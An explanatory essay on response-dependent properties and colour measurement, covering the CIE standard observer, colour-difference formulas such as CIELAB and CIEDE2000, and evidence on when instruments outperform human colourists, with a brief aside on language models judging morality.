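# Whether an instrument can judge better than people where human responses set the standard: color, moral judgment and language models

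## What it means for a property to depend on human responses

A property is response-dependent if a thing has it because suitable observers would respond to that thing in a certain way under suitable conditions. Color is the usual example, along with taste, smell and sound, and some philosophers extend the idea to being funny or being morally wrong. The sensory cases are traditionally called *secondary qualities*, a term John Locke introduced in the seventeenth century to contrast them with *primary qualities* such as shape, solidity, motion and number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that a square surface is square however anyone perceives it, whereas an apple's being red seems to depend on how the apple looks to people.

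People trust instruments over their own eyes when two batches of paint have to match. This is consistent with color's dependence on human responses, though it looks paradoxical. If "red" means roughly "looks red to normal people in normal light", people would seem to be the final authority on what is red, and an instrument could at best match their judgments. Explaining why there is no contradiction requires stating more exactly what depends on what.

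### The biconditional

The philosopher Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in his part of a symposium about value, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Philosophers usually state the dependence as a biconditional, a claim of the form "if and only if":

*x is F if and only if x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.*

For color, the letters work out as follows.

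- *x* is the thing in question, say a tomato, and *F* is the property, being red.
- *R* is the response, here the tomato's looking red to someone. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, requires that R involve some mental process, so sweating and digesting do not qualify.
- *S* is the group whose responses count: people with normal color vision. Someone with red-green color blindness is outside it.
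- *C* is the situation in which they count. Crispin Wright, whose account of secondary qualities the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, asks for a surface in full view, fairly still, not too far off and in good light. By good light he means what one finds outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must also be attentive and clear-headed, and must have the concept of the color.

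The word "would" is there because a tomato in a closed refrigerator is still red even though nobody can see it. Redness on this account is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. But looking at a thing can mislead if it changes the thing's color. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room and turns green when someone switches on the light. It would not look red under good conditions, even though it was red in the dark. Johnston points out that something similar happens inside the eye. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the retina's rods, is crimson in near darkness, but light turns it yellow and then transparent. People know it is crimson because they can view it in light too dim to start the change. Johnston proposes that a thing has the disposition if its own intrinsic features would cause the response, leaving such interference aside.

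S and C in the biconditional cannot be defined as "whatever it takes to get the answer right". *Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008) shows why with the claim that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can accurately identify shapes by sight, in conditions that suit judging shape by sight. This is true, but a similar claim would be true of any visible property, so it tells us nothing about squareness in particular. For color, "normal" has to mean something one can check without already knowing the object's color, such as statistically ordinary eyes and ordinary daylight. An instrument maker also needs a definition of this kind, because nobody can build an imitation of an observer described only as "the one who gets it right".

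### One person's response and the defining response

The response in the biconditional, or the *defining response*, is the one that the specified observers would give under the specified conditions. Any one person's actual response may differ from it because the person is tired, color-blind or inattentive, or because the light is bad.

Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, separates two claims. The first is that "blue" applies to things that look blue to perceivers. The second is that "blue" applies to things that look blue to perceivers in normal conditions. Only the second is a response-dependence claim in the modern sense. It implies that perceivers in normal conditions can neither mistake a thing's color nor miss it, a consequence that Jaffro credits to the philosopher Philip Pettit. But people spend much of their lives outside those conditions, where they can be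 wrong. Someone who picks out socks by a bedside lamp before dawn may be sure that both are black, then find at the window that one is navy. People also cannot always tell when they are outside normal conditions. Wright requires that the observer have no doubt that the conditions hold, and a man who doesn't know he is color-blind meets that requirement.

Distinguishing the two responses removes most of the apparent paradox. The instrument is being compared with a particular person, judging at a particular time and under particular lighting. It does better if its classifications agree with the defining response more often than the person's do. The biconditional allows this, but it doesn't allow an instrument to do better than the defining response itself. If people with normal vision, attentive and in good daylight, all see a tomato as red and the instrument classes it as green, the instrument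 is wrong. Elections work in much the same way. Votes determine the winner, and a good pollster may still predict the result more reliably than any single voter could, but if the poll and the count disagree, the poll is wrong.

### Which side explains the other

The biconditional means that two things go together, but it leaves open which holds because of the other. The oldest discussion of that question is in Plato's *Euthyphro* (available in English translation from the Perseus Digital Library). Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

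Socrates points out that a thing is a carried thing because somebody carries it, not the other way around. In the same way, a thing is beloved because somebody loves it. Euthyphro accepts this, and he also accepts that the gods love the holy because it is holy. These two admissions are inconsistent with his definition. If "holy" and "dear to the gods" named the same thing, one could swap them, and the gods would love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, which Euthyphro has just denied. Socrates concludes that the two differ, and that Euthyphro has mentioned only something that happens to the holy without saying what it is.

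The argument depends on Euthyphro's second admission. Someone who believes that the gods' love makes an act holy would not grant it, and Socrates gives no independent reason to accept it. The question still stands, though. Wright calls it the question of the order of determination, and asks it about human judgments instead of divine love.

Yates puts shape and color side by side to show the difference. It may well be true that a thing is square if and only if it is disposed to look square to normal people in normal conditions. It may equally be true that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to them. But in the case of shape people's judgments merely reflect which things were square already, while in the case of color their judgments can plausibly determine which things count as red. One sign of this is how we could come to know each claim. That well-lit square things look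 square to ordinary people is something we would have to find out, since our eyes might have distorted shapes. That well-lit red things look red to ordinary people seems to follow from what "red" means. (Wright sets four conditions, this among them, that a biconditional must meet before responses count as doing the determining.)

An instrument that judges better than people is puzzling only if human responses determine whether a thing has the property being judged. If responses only detect the property, human sight is just one measuring device among others. All normal observers in perfect light could be wrong about whether a corner is a right angle, and a carpenter's square could show it. With color, no further fact could show that all of them were wrong. An instrument can therefore judge color better than a particular person only by coming closer than that person to the defining response.

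### Concepts and properties

Johnston originally defined response-dependence for concepts. A concept is response-dependent if it is bound up with concepts of how we respond in certain conditions. Whether the property depends on responses is a separate question, because two concepts can refer to the same property. Being water and being H2O are the same property, yet a person can have the concept of water without having heard of hydrogen. Similarly, people could in principle grasp redness only through how things look, even if redness itself were a physical feature that didn't depend on how anyone sees.

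Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, describes a theory of each kind. According to the first, which Johnston explored, redness is the disposition to look red, which means having some underlying feature or other that makes a thing look red. The property itself therefore involves human responses. Pettit developed the second theory with Frank Jackson. In this theory, people learn the word "red" from how things look. When they disagree, they discount some of the appearances because they want the word to stand for one objective property that they share. "Normal conditions" are whatever conditions survive this practice of sorting out disagreements. The word may end up referring to a physical property, such as surface reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Human responses explain why the word refers to that property but are not part of the property.

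If Pettit is right, an instrument can detect red things much as a laboratory test detects water. On his view, the way things look fixes which property "red" refers to, and a device that measures reflectance can then find that property in a tomato nobody has seen. His theory also preserves the common-sense idea that tomatoes look red because they are red. Johnston came to think that the dispositional theory cannot preserve this idea, because replacing "red" with "disposed to look red" in "it is disposed to look red because it is red" turns the explanation into a repetition. Peter Menzies and Pettit replied that one can ask why a thing has a disposition or why it displays it on some occasion, and that the second question still has an informative answer. Yates is unsure that this reply is enough, since it is doubtful whether dispositions cause their own displays.

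In a 2002 paper, Jackson and Pettit acknowledged a problem with Pettit's theory, which is that observers might fail to converge on any one property even in favorable conditions. Johnston's example of Zinka the canary shows how this could matter. Zinka and a lifelike color photograph of her both look canary yellow, but the physical property that causes this look in her feathers is very different from the one that causes it in the print. Anyone who identifies canary yellow with its physical causes has to identify it with a list of alternative properties that have little in common except how they look. Johnston also observes that everybody who can see colors knows that canary yellow is not a shade of blue. If colors were simply families of physically similar surfaces, we would need laboratory work to confirm this, and it might turn out to be false.

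Johnston counts this in favor of the dispositional theory, at least as an account of what we can know by looking. The choice between the theories hardly matters for the instrument. On either theory, a sensor can respond to something physical in the tomato, but its readings alone do not determine what counts as red or yellow. The instrument also needs a record of which physical differences affect what people see. In color measurement, that record is the standard observer, an agreed table of average human color-matching data.

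Some scientists reject the question about properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who holds that neither objects nor lights have colors in anything like the way we experience them, and that color is a psychological property of our visual experiences. If Palmer is right, no instrument or person can find redness in a tomato. But he grants that physical properties of objects and lights cause those experiences, so an instrument could still predict how the tomato would look to most people in daylight, and do so better than a tired person under a bad lamp. Comparing the instrument with human judges requires only that it can make such predictions.

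### The moral version of the question

In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates remarks that people can settle disagreements about size by measuring and about weight by using a scale, but that disagreements about right and wrong make enemies because nothing comparable settles them. A response-dependent account of morality would at least give wrongness the same form as redness. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) uses one scheme for both, a disposition to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions, with disapproval as the simplest candidate for the moral response. In Michael Smith's version, as Jaffro reports it, the right act is the one that fully rational agents would want done, and ideal observer theories likewise appeal to a judge better placed than most of us. The candidate instrument is now a language model, an AI system trained on large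 amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Someone might describe to it a nurse who lies to a dying patient about his son's arrest, and ask whether the lie was wrong or how people would judge it. A survey could check the answer to the second question. The first can have a response-dependent answer only once somebody has said whose responses count and under what conditions, and all sides accept no standard for morality equivalent to ordinary eyes at noon on a cloudy day for color.

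## How a color instrument is built from human responses

In the 1920s, W. D. Wright at Imperial College in London and J. Guild at the National Physical Laboratory tested seventeen people to gather the data behind the standard observer. They asked people to adjust one light until it looked the same as another, rather than to say what color a light was.

### The matching experiment

In a color-matching experiment, a person looks at a small field divided in two. One side shows a test light of a single wavelength, and the other shows a mixture of three lights, called primaries, which are usually red, green and blue. The person adjusts the primaries until the two sides look the same, and the experimenter records the amount of each. They then repeat the process at the next wavelength. Three primaries are enough because the eye has three kinds of cone cell, the cells that handle color in good light.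 Two lights that have the same effect on each kind of cone look the same even if they are physically quite different, which is known as metamerism.

Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* retraces both experiments. Wright tested ten people with normal color vision, using primaries with wavelengths of 650, 530 and 460 nanometers (nm). The field was about two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumbnail at half a meter, so that the light fell on the center of the retina, where there are only cones. Guild tested seven people and made the primaries by putting colored filters in front of white lamps. He measured at only 36 wavelengths and drew curves to fill in the rest.

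Wright and Guild used different primaries, but their results can be compared. An experimenter who knows how to match one set of primaries with another can use arithmetic to convert settings from the first set to the second. Wright and Guild each converted their own results to the National Physical Laboratory's three standard primaries. After Wright published his converted table, Guild noticed that it was almost identical to his own. Seventeen people is a small sample, and this agreement between two laboratories with different equipment is the best reason to trust the results. Wright's ten observers also agreed closely with one another about lights of a single wavelength. They agreed much less about a standard white light, for which the share of red in the mixture ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. Broadbent attributes this variation to differences in the amount of yellow pigment over the center of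 the retina.

### From seventeen people to a table

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, after its French name) wanted everyone to use a single table. Guild averaged the two sets of results and smoothed them by hand, drawing the best curve through the measured points on a large chart and moving stray in-between points onto it. Some of the steps are lost because Guild and a colleague corrected an error in one of Wright's figures without saying which, and never published the smoothed table. Broadbent suspects they were hurrying to finish before the CIE met in 1931.

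The CIE also wanted the table to agree with an existing brightness table, V(λ), which gives the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength and was also based on human responses. According to ISO/CIE's *CIE Standard colorimetric observers* (1991), the averages needed only slight adjustment to fit it. CIE's *Colorimetry, 3rd edition* (2004) acknowledges that the brightness table's values are too low in the blue, but the CIE has not changed the color-matching data. Because Wright and Guild tested only wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nm, the color-matching entries outside that range are extrapolations.

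The result was the CIE 1931 standard observer, which ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019) still specifies. It is a table of three numbers for each wavelength. ISO/CIE defines it as an "ideal observer" who would make the color matches in the table. None of the seventeen people may have made exactly those matches. In the biconditional, the table replaces S, the subjects whose responses count.

### Negative settings and imaginary primaries

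Some of the numbers in the first version of the table were negative. This sounds impossible, since no lamp can give less than no light. The trouble arises with a test light such as the blue-green at 500 nm. Mixtures of the green and blue primaries look too pale beside it, whatever the proportions. The experimenter's way out is to add some of the red primary to the *test* side, which makes the test light paler until green and blue can match it. In the units of the CIE's table, the match is

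test light + 0.072 red = 0.085 green + 0.048 blue.

Moving the red to the other side of the match, as in algebra, gives it a setting of −0.072. This is valid as long as adding the same light to both sides of a match leaves them matching.

In 1931 people did these calculations by hand, and minus signs were a nuisance. The CIE therefore rewrote the table in terms of three new primaries, X, Y and Z, using fixed equations. The equation for Y is

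Y = 1.0000 R + 4.5907 G + 0.0601 B.

Putting the three settings for 500 nm into the equations gives X = 0.005, Y = 0.323 and Z = 0.272. All three values are positive, as they are at every other wavelength, and the CIE chose the weights for Y so that it reproduces the brightness table. The new primaries are imaginary, which means no lamp could produce them. The numbers are still the same people's settings, expressed in different units much as a temperature in Fahrenheit can be restated in Celsius.

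### From a spectrum to three numbers

The new columns have the symbols x̄, ȳ and z̄ and are called the color-matching functions. With them one can calculate the tristimulus values of any surface, the three numbers that state how its light would affect the standard observer:

X = k ∫ S(λ) R(λ) x̄(λ) dλ

Y = k ∫ S(λ) R(λ) ȳ(λ) dλ

Z = k ∫ S(λ) R(λ) z̄(λ) dλ

- *λ* (lambda) is the wavelength.
- *S(λ)* is how much power the lighting has at that wavelength. For daylight, the CIE supplies a standard table, D65.
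- *R(λ)* is the fraction of that light which the surface reflects.
- *x̄(λ)*, *ȳ(λ)* and *z̄(λ)* are the entries in the standard observer's table.
- *∫ … dλ* means multiplying the three quantities at each wavelength and adding up the results across the visible spectrum.
- *k* is a scaling constant, 100 / ∫ S(λ) ȳ(λ) dλ, which makes Y equal 100 for a perfect white.

S and R are physical quantities that a laboratory can measure without asking anyone how a color looks. Human responses enter the calculation through x̄, ȳ and z̄, and through k, which contains ȳ.

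This simplified example uses five wavelengths instead of the dozens in a real calculation. The reflectances are invented to resemble a red paint, and the other figures are rounded from the CIE's tables.

| Wavelength (nm) | S (daylight) | R (paint) | S × R | x̄ | ȳ | z̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 117 | 0.05 | 5.85 | 0.336 | 0.038 | 1.772 |
| 500 | 109 | 0.05 | 5.45 | 0.005 | 0.323 | 0.272 |
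| 550 | 104 | 0.05 | 5.20 | 0.433 | 0.995 | 0.009 |
| 600 | 90 | 0.40 | 36.0 | 1.062 | 0.631 | 0.001 |
| 650 | 80 | 0.60 | 48.0 | 0.284 | 0.107 | 0.000 |

Multiplying each S × R by the x̄ in its row and adding the products gives 56.1. The same procedure gives 35.0 with ȳ and 11.9 with z̄. The constant k is 100 divided by the sum of S × ȳ over all the rows, which is 208.5, so k is 0.480. Multiplying the first three sums by k gives the paint's tristimulus values, X = 26.9, Y = 16.8 and Z = 5.7. These values are rough because the calculation uses only five wavelengths. For a perfect white, it gives 97.5, 100 and 114.2, whereas the CIE's figures, calculated at 5 nm intervals, are 95.0, 100 and 108.9.

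Wright's and Guild's observers matched lights of one wavelength at a time, and none of them saw this paint. To predict a match for it, the calculation assumes that matches add up. If one mixture matches one light and another mixture matches a second light, the two mixtures together should match the two lights together. This is an empirical claim about human vision. ISO/CIE reports that it sometimes fails in experiments but holds well enough for most practical color matching. Researchers can therefore use the table to predict matches that nobody has made, but only because experimenters had tested this assumption.

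### Two kinds of instrument

Early colorimeters required a person to look into them and make the match. According to ISO/CIE, calculation replaced this method because people with normal color vision made different matches and the work was slow. An instrument without a human observer has to incorporate the standard observer's table into its results, usually in one of two ways.

A filter colorimeter has three or more light sensors, each behind a colored glass filter. The maker chooses the filters so that the sensors' sensitivity to different wavelengths imitates x̄, ȳ and z̄. Each sensor's sensitivity, filter included, must be a weighted sum of these three matching functions, a requirement called the *Luther condition*. A fixed formula can then convert the readings into X, Y and Z, even if no sensor matches any one of the curves. A colorimeter that fails the condition can give different readings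 for two lights that match for the standard observer, or the same reading for two that don't. Real filters meet the condition only approximately, and they vary in manufacture and change with age.

A spectrophotometer uses human data only in its software. The instrument spreads the reflected light out by wavelength and measures each narrow band separately. It commonly takes readings every 10 nm from 400 to 700 nm, which gives 31 numbers. The CIE recommends finer steps for accurate work, with bands about 5 nm wide. These readings give R(λ), which doesn't depend on human vision. The software then multiplies R(λ) by S and the matching functions, as in the table above.

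The spectrophotometer usually costs more than the colorimeter, but it can be used to compare colors under different lights and for different observers. From one measurement of each of two paints, the software can calculate whether they match in daylight and then, with another column for S, whether they still match under a tungsten bulb. A colorimeter for surfaces has one built-in lamp, and its results apply only to that light. To switch to a different observer, a spectrophotometer needs only a new table, whereas a colorimeter would need new filters. In *Recommendations on calculation of tristimulus values* (2025), the International Color Consortium expects an observer from 2015 to give the best results where accurate prediction is the main aim. Newer tables still depend on human observers. Brainard and Stockman point out in *Colorimetry* that the CIE's proposed functions for the cones are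 based mainly on measurements of people's responses.

### Tiles, angles and lamps

Calibrating the instrument takes only physical measurements, so nobody has to judge a color. The reference for reflectance is an ideal white surface that reflects all the light falling on it, evenly in every direction. No real material does this, so laboratories use substances such as pressed barium sulfate and measure how far they fall short of the ideal. The instrument's user has a white tile whose reflectance was established in this way. If the tile is known to reflect 98% of the light at 600 nm and the sensor registers 4,900 units from it, a paint that gives a reading of 2,000 units must reflect 40% at that wavelength. The strength of the instrument's lamp doesn't affect the result as long as it stays steady between the two readings. Colored tiles with known values can reveal errors that a white tile would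 miss.

The instrument must also fix the angles of the light and the sensor, because a glossy red car door can look nearly white where it reflects the sky. One standard arrangement lights the sample at 45 degrees and places the sensor directly above, out of the way of the mirror-like reflection. Another lights the sample from all sides inside a white sphere and measures from 8 degrees off the perpendicular, with or without the mirror-like reflection. The two can give different numbers for the same glossy sample. According to the CIE, measurements agree better with the eye when these angles are closer to the ones at which people look at the sample. The CIE also discourages using the word "viewing" for what an instrument does, because it blurs the distinction between measuring and seeing.

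For lighting, the CIE distinguishes an *illuminant*, which is a table of power at each wavelength, from a *source*, which is an actual lamp. Illuminant A corresponds to a tungsten lamp that can be built to specification. D65, which represents daylight, is harder to produce, and in 2004 the CIE could not recommend any artificial source for it. For most samples, a spectrophotometer avoids this problem because the D65 table is used afterwards, when the color is calculated. The instrument's lamp only has to be steady and give enough light at every wavelength. Fluorescent samples are an exception because they absorb ultraviolet light and re-emit it as visible light, so their color depends on how much ultraviolet the lamp emits.

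### How different two colors look

Tristimulus values are good for deciding whether two colors match, but poor for measuring how different the colors look when they don't. *Standard Practice for Computing the Colors of Objects by Using the CIE System* cautions that they are not meant for measuring such differences. For example, raising Y from 5 to 10 makes a dark surface look much lighter, while raising it from 50 to 55 makes little difference.

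In 1976 the CIE recommended a rescaling, CIELAB, in which equal distances are meant to look roughly equal. It compares each tristimulus value with that of a white surface in the same light (Xₙ, Yₙ, Zₙ) and takes cube roots, with a separate rule for very dark colors:

L* = 116 (Y/Yₙ)^⅓ − 16

a* = 500 [(X/Xₙ)^⅓ − (Y/Yₙ)^⅓]

b* = 200 [(Y/Yₙ)^⅓ − (Z/Zₙ)^⅓]

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Positive a* is toward red and negative toward green, while positive b* is toward yellow and negative toward blue. Raising Y from 5 to 10 adds about 11 to L*, while raising it from 50 to 55 adds about 3. The formula uses a cube root because of how people see, not because the physics of light requires one.

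The red paint in the example comes out at L* = 48.0, a* = 49.7 and b* = 36.6. Suppose a second batch measures 47.0, 51.7 and 34.6. The color difference, ΔE, is the straight-line distance between the two points:

ΔE = √[(−1.0)² + (2.0)² + (−2.0)²] = √9 = 3.0

Factories found that a ΔE of 3 looked larger in some parts of CIELAB than in others, so the space is not perfectly even. *A formula for evaluating colour differences for thread sewn into fabric samples* (Steder, 2012) describes how the thread manufacturer Coats worked on this problem in the 1970s and developed a new formula from a large number of pairs of cards wound with colored thread. A modified version, called CMC after the Colour Measurement Committee of the Society of Dyers and Colourists, became a standard in the textile industry. CMC gives differences in lightness, vividness and hue separate weights, which depend on the color.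 Users can also adjust the weights for a material, and they commonly halve the weight of lightness for textiles.

The CIE's own later formula, CIEDE2000, works on the same principle. It reduces differences in vividness and hue when the colors are already vivid, stretches the red-green scale near gray, and has a special correction for blues. For the two batches of red paint it gives 1.9 instead of 3.0. A gray with L* = 48, a* = 0 and b* = 0 and a second sample at 47, 2 and −2 differ by the same amounts as the reds, so they are also 3.0 apart in CIELAB, but CIEDE2000 gives 3.5. The result is nearly twice as large for the grays as for the reds because people notice a slight tint in a gray more easily than an equal shift in a strong red. That fact had to come from people judging how different pairs of samples looked, because measuring the paint could not reveal it.

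CIEDE2000 also specifies the conditions it is meant for. An observer with normal color vision looks at two uniform samples that touch each other, on a medium gray background, under simulated daylight of 1,000 lux. The difference between the samples should be no more than 5 CIELAB units. These conditions are the C of the biconditional, stated precisely enough for a laboratory to set them up. Steder found that changing the type of sample and how it was presented could significantly alter the difference people saw between two colors. This is a practical problem when a thread that matched on a card is sewn into a leather seat.

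People's judgments are also the test of a formula. Melgosa, Nobbs and colleagues (2016), in *Recommended Method for Evaluating the Performance of Colour-Difference Formulae*, score formulas by how closely their results match the differences people see. By that measure, they could not recommend any color space in which straight-line distance did significantly better than CIEDE2000. When a formula disagrees with the average observer under the stated conditions, the formula needs correcting, as CIELAB did.

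### What the instrument leaves out

These formulas have no terms for the observer's fatigue, memory of a color, or expectations about it. A shopper who tries to match a sofa at home from memory may pick the wrong curtain fabric, and a decorator who has compared whites all afternoon may stop noticing differences, but an instrument has neither problem. The omissions are an advantage in judging color because the standard is the response of an attentive person looking at the thing in good conditions, and fatigue and faulty memory only move people's judgments away from that standard.

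Leaving out the surroundings is more of a limitation. A gray patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, even to an attentive observer in perfect light, but its tristimulus values are the same on both. CIEDE2000 specifies one background, so its results may not hold for another. Predicting how a color looks in varied surroundings requires another type of formula, a color appearance model, which CIE's *Colorimetry, 4th edition* includes among its more advanced topics. Such models also need evidence from human observers.

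The instrument also does not name colors. It gives values such as 26.9, 16.8 and 5.7, and Wright's and Guild's experiments never required people to use the word "red". For an instrument to sort tomatoes into red and orange, someone has to set the boundary, presumably by finding out what people call red. Similarly, the buyer and the seller have to agree on a limit to decide whether a color difference of 1.9 is small enough to sell the second batch of paint.

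## When an instrument is more accurate than individual observers

Once a buyer and a seller have agreed on a limit, a trained colorist can judge by eye which batches of paint fall within it, or a spectrophotometer can determine this by calculation. The case for trusting the instrument over the colorist has four premises.

1. Whether a thing has a response-dependent property depends on the defining response.
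2. One judge of the property is more accurate than another if its judgments come closer, on average, to the defining response.
3. An individual's actual responses often differ from the defining response.
4. An instrument that incorporates enough data about human responses can differ from it less.

An instrument can therefore be more accurate than an individual even though human responses set the standard. The first two premises are matters of definition. Everyday mistakes, such as taking a navy sock for a black one, support the third. The fourth is an empirical claim about particular instruments, so it needs evidence, and it has proved false for some of them.

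### Bias and noise

In an experiment published in 1942, David MacAdam had one person match the same 25 colors repeatedly, about 10,000 times in all. *Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002) describes how the observer adjusted a single control until one half of a field matched the other, and did this 50 times for each direction in which the color could vary. The settings scattered around an average. Such scatter in one person's judgments of the same thing is called *noise*. A person can also be off in the same direction every time, perhaps because the lenses of their eyes have yellowed with age, and this is called *bias*. MacAdam's experiment could measure his observer's noise, but detecting a bias requires comparing the observer with other people. Steder reports that when later researchers tested several observers, the averages agreed well with MacAdam's results, but individuals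 differed from one another.

A simple model puts the two kinds of error together:

person's judgment = reference value + personal bias + momentary noise

instrument's reading = reference value + fixed bias + a little noise

The reference value is what the defining response implies, for example the lightness that a gray card has for the average normal observer in standard daylight. Suppose that people's biases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1.0 lightness units, and that each person's noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. The instrument always reads 0.6 too light, with noise of only 0.1. (These figures are invented.)

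The usual measure of typical error is the root-mean-square error. One squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. If bias and noise are independent, their squares simply add:

person: √(1.0² + 0.8²) = √1.64 ≈ 1.28

instrument: √(0.6² + 0.1²) = √0.37 ≈ 0.61

The instrument's typical error is less than half the person's, even though the instrument is never exactly right and some people have almost no bias. Someone with no bias would still have a typical error of 0.8 from noise.

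The instrument's advantage is smaller on a single card. If the errors follow a bell curve, a person picked at random will be more accurate than the instrument about 36% of the time. A colorist who remembers catching the instrument in a mistake may well be right about that card.

Averaging the judgments of independent people reduces the error because their individual errors partly cancel. The average of *n* people has a typical error of √(1.64/*n*). The average of four people is slightly less accurate than the instrument, and the average of five is slightly more accurate.

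| Judge | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, judging once | 1.0 (varies from person to person) | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| A person with no bias, judging once | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Average of four people | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Instrument | 0.6 (fixed) | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Average of five people | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Instrument with its bias halved | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

Bias and noise need different remedies. If one person judges the same card twenty times and averages the results, most of the noise disappears but all of the bias remains. About 45% of the people in the example have a bias smaller than 0.6, so they could become more accurate than the instrument by averaging enough repeated judgments. Averaging repeated readings from the instrument helps almost not at all because it has so little noise, but calibration can reduce its bias. If a technician halves that bias, it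 takes the average of seventeen people's judgments to be more accurate than the instrument.

People's biases average out to zero in this model because the reference value is itself the average response of normal observers in the specified conditions. As more people judge the card under those conditions, their average approaches the reference value and eventually becomes more accurate than any instrument with a fixed bias.

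The guarantee no longer holds when the conditions are wrong, because averaging reduces only the errors that people do not share. Suppose that five colorists work under the same yellowish lamp, which shifts all their judgments by 0.7. Their average now has a typical error of about 0.90, and even the average of a thousand colorists under that lamp could not get below 0.7. The instrument would be more accurate than either group.

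Measurement specialists distinguish *precision*, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, from *trueness*, which is how close the average of many measurements comes to the reference value. The instrument in the example has excellent precision and mediocre trueness. Anyone can check precision by measuring twice, but checking trueness requires knowing the reference value.

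### Passing and failing cloth

In a textile pass/fail test, colorists compare a batch with a standard and accept or reject it as a match. H. R. Davidson and E. Friede published one such test in 1953, in which eight trained colorists judged 287 pairs of samples, which according to Steder were dyed carpet yarns compared with nineteen standards. According to a later analysis by McLaren (1970), cited in Westland and Pan's (2017) review of instrumental pass/fail decisions, the colorists rejected 24.5% of the pairs they should have passed and passed 13.3% of the pairs they should have rejected. Westland and Pan add that in several such studies, as many as 25% of professionals' decisions were wrong.

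"Should have" needs explaining, since no physical measurement can determine whether two yarns look alike enough. Luo describes McLaren's measure of wrong decisions, in which a sample passes if more than half of the observers accept it. If six of eight colorists accept a yarn, the two who reject it have made wrong decisions. A colorist's error rate is therefore how often one trained professional disagrees with the majority. That majority is a small panel's estimate of the defining response, so this is the right kind of comparison for testing the fourth premise.

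The comparison between colorists and a formula has two biases, which work in opposite directions. Counting each colorist's own vote toward the majority slightly overstates the colorists' accuracy. Scoring the formula with whichever limit on ΔE gives the fewest wrong decisions overstates the formula's accuracy, because a factory has to choose its limit before it sees the batches.

Instruments initially did worse than people at judging color differences. McLaren tested seven color-difference formulas against three sets of visual judgments and found the Adams-Nickerson formula consistently better than the others. He calculated that using even this formula would increase the number of wrong decisions. All of the extra mistakes would be rejections of acceptable samples, so the dyer would lose money but the customer wouldn't receive more bad cloth.

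Jaeckel reported a more favorable result in 1973, from over 37,000 decisions on 854 textile samples. He had left out samples that nearly everyone accepted or nearly everyone rejected, so the remaining ones were the harder cases. The best of his twenty formulas did significantly better than assessors who were too severe or too lenient, and no worse than assessors of the correct severity. Severity is a personal bias in the sense of the model, so the formula outperformed only the assessors with a large bias.

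The CIE recommended CIELAB three years later, but Westland and Pan repeat a judgment, which they credit to the color scientist B. Rigg, that pass/fail decisions based on its plain ΔE would be no better than those of a single observer. The weakness was CIELAB's unevenness, meaning that the same ΔE can correspond to a larger visible difference in some colors than in others. The instruments' readings were precise enough.

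The thread manufacturer Coats made more progress by collecting more human judgments. Luo describes two sets of data behind its formula, JPC79, the forerunner of CMC. In one, eight professional colorists judged over 600 pairs of thread samples around 55 standards. In the other, a single observer judged more than 8,000 pairs around some 600 colors. Steder reports that in a commercial test the finished formula made fewer wrong decisions than the best color matcher in a group at Coats, which is a harder test than beating the average one. His summary doesn't give the margin, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

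A formula can be more accurate than the observer who supplied much of its data. In the model, fitting a smooth formula to thousands of judgments averages out that observer's noise, while the observer's own judgment of each new sample is still noisy. Any bias the observer had passes into the formula, which is a good reason for also having a panel of eight.

Later formulas have improved further, and Luo's figures allow a rough comparison with groups of people. He scores each formula with an index that is approximately its percentage error in predicting the differences people see. On four combined sets of data, CIELAB scores 56, CMC 38 and CIEDE2000 33. CIEDE2000 had an advantage because its developers had fitted it to the same data. Luo puts the error in the visual results at no more than about 10% for careful work with a panel of twenty or more observers, although some estimates are as high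 as 28%. So even the best formula was less accurate than a good panel, much as the instrument in the worked example is less accurate than a large enough group.

Early studies of thread and of paint both suggested that the same difference in L* looks bigger between dark colors than between light ones. New experiments for CIEDE2000 showed the opposite trend among colors darker than a middle gray. Luo calls the discrepancy a mystery and notes that it is many times larger than random error could explain. He suggests that the background may have played a part, since differences look unusually large between samples that are close to it in lightness. If so, whole panels shared a bias, as the colorists under the yellowish lamp did.

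The colorists may also have been judging more than how different two samples looked. Luo calls that visible difference *perceptibility* and separates it from *acceptability*, or whether the difference is small enough to sell, which production costs and customers' opinions affect. Steder mentions evidence that people in industry more often reject a mismatch on the yellow side of a standard, and that criteria vary markedly between industries. A colorist who rejects a yellowish white may therefore see the same difference as everyone else and correctly predict that the customer will send it back. This is a bias when measured against perceptibility, but it may be useful knowledge for the dyer. The CIE used only perceptibility data to develop its formulas.

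In textile firms, people and instruments can look more evenly matched. Steen and Dupont (2002) examined 1,830 measurements and observations from industry in *Defining a practical method of ascertaining textile color acceptability* and concluded that human judgments were as liable to error as instrument measurements. They blamed surface effects, which often mislead the observer, and proposed a sorting method that combines the two. Under the model, combining them makes sense because a person and an instrument make mostly different mistakes.

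### The shade of a tooth

Before making a crown, a dentist has to record the color of the neighboring teeth. Dentists traditionally hold tabs from a shade guide beside the tooth and pick the closest match. Several companies now sell spectrophotometers for this purpose. Studies have often compared their readings with dentists' choices, but studies that could show which was right are much harder to find.

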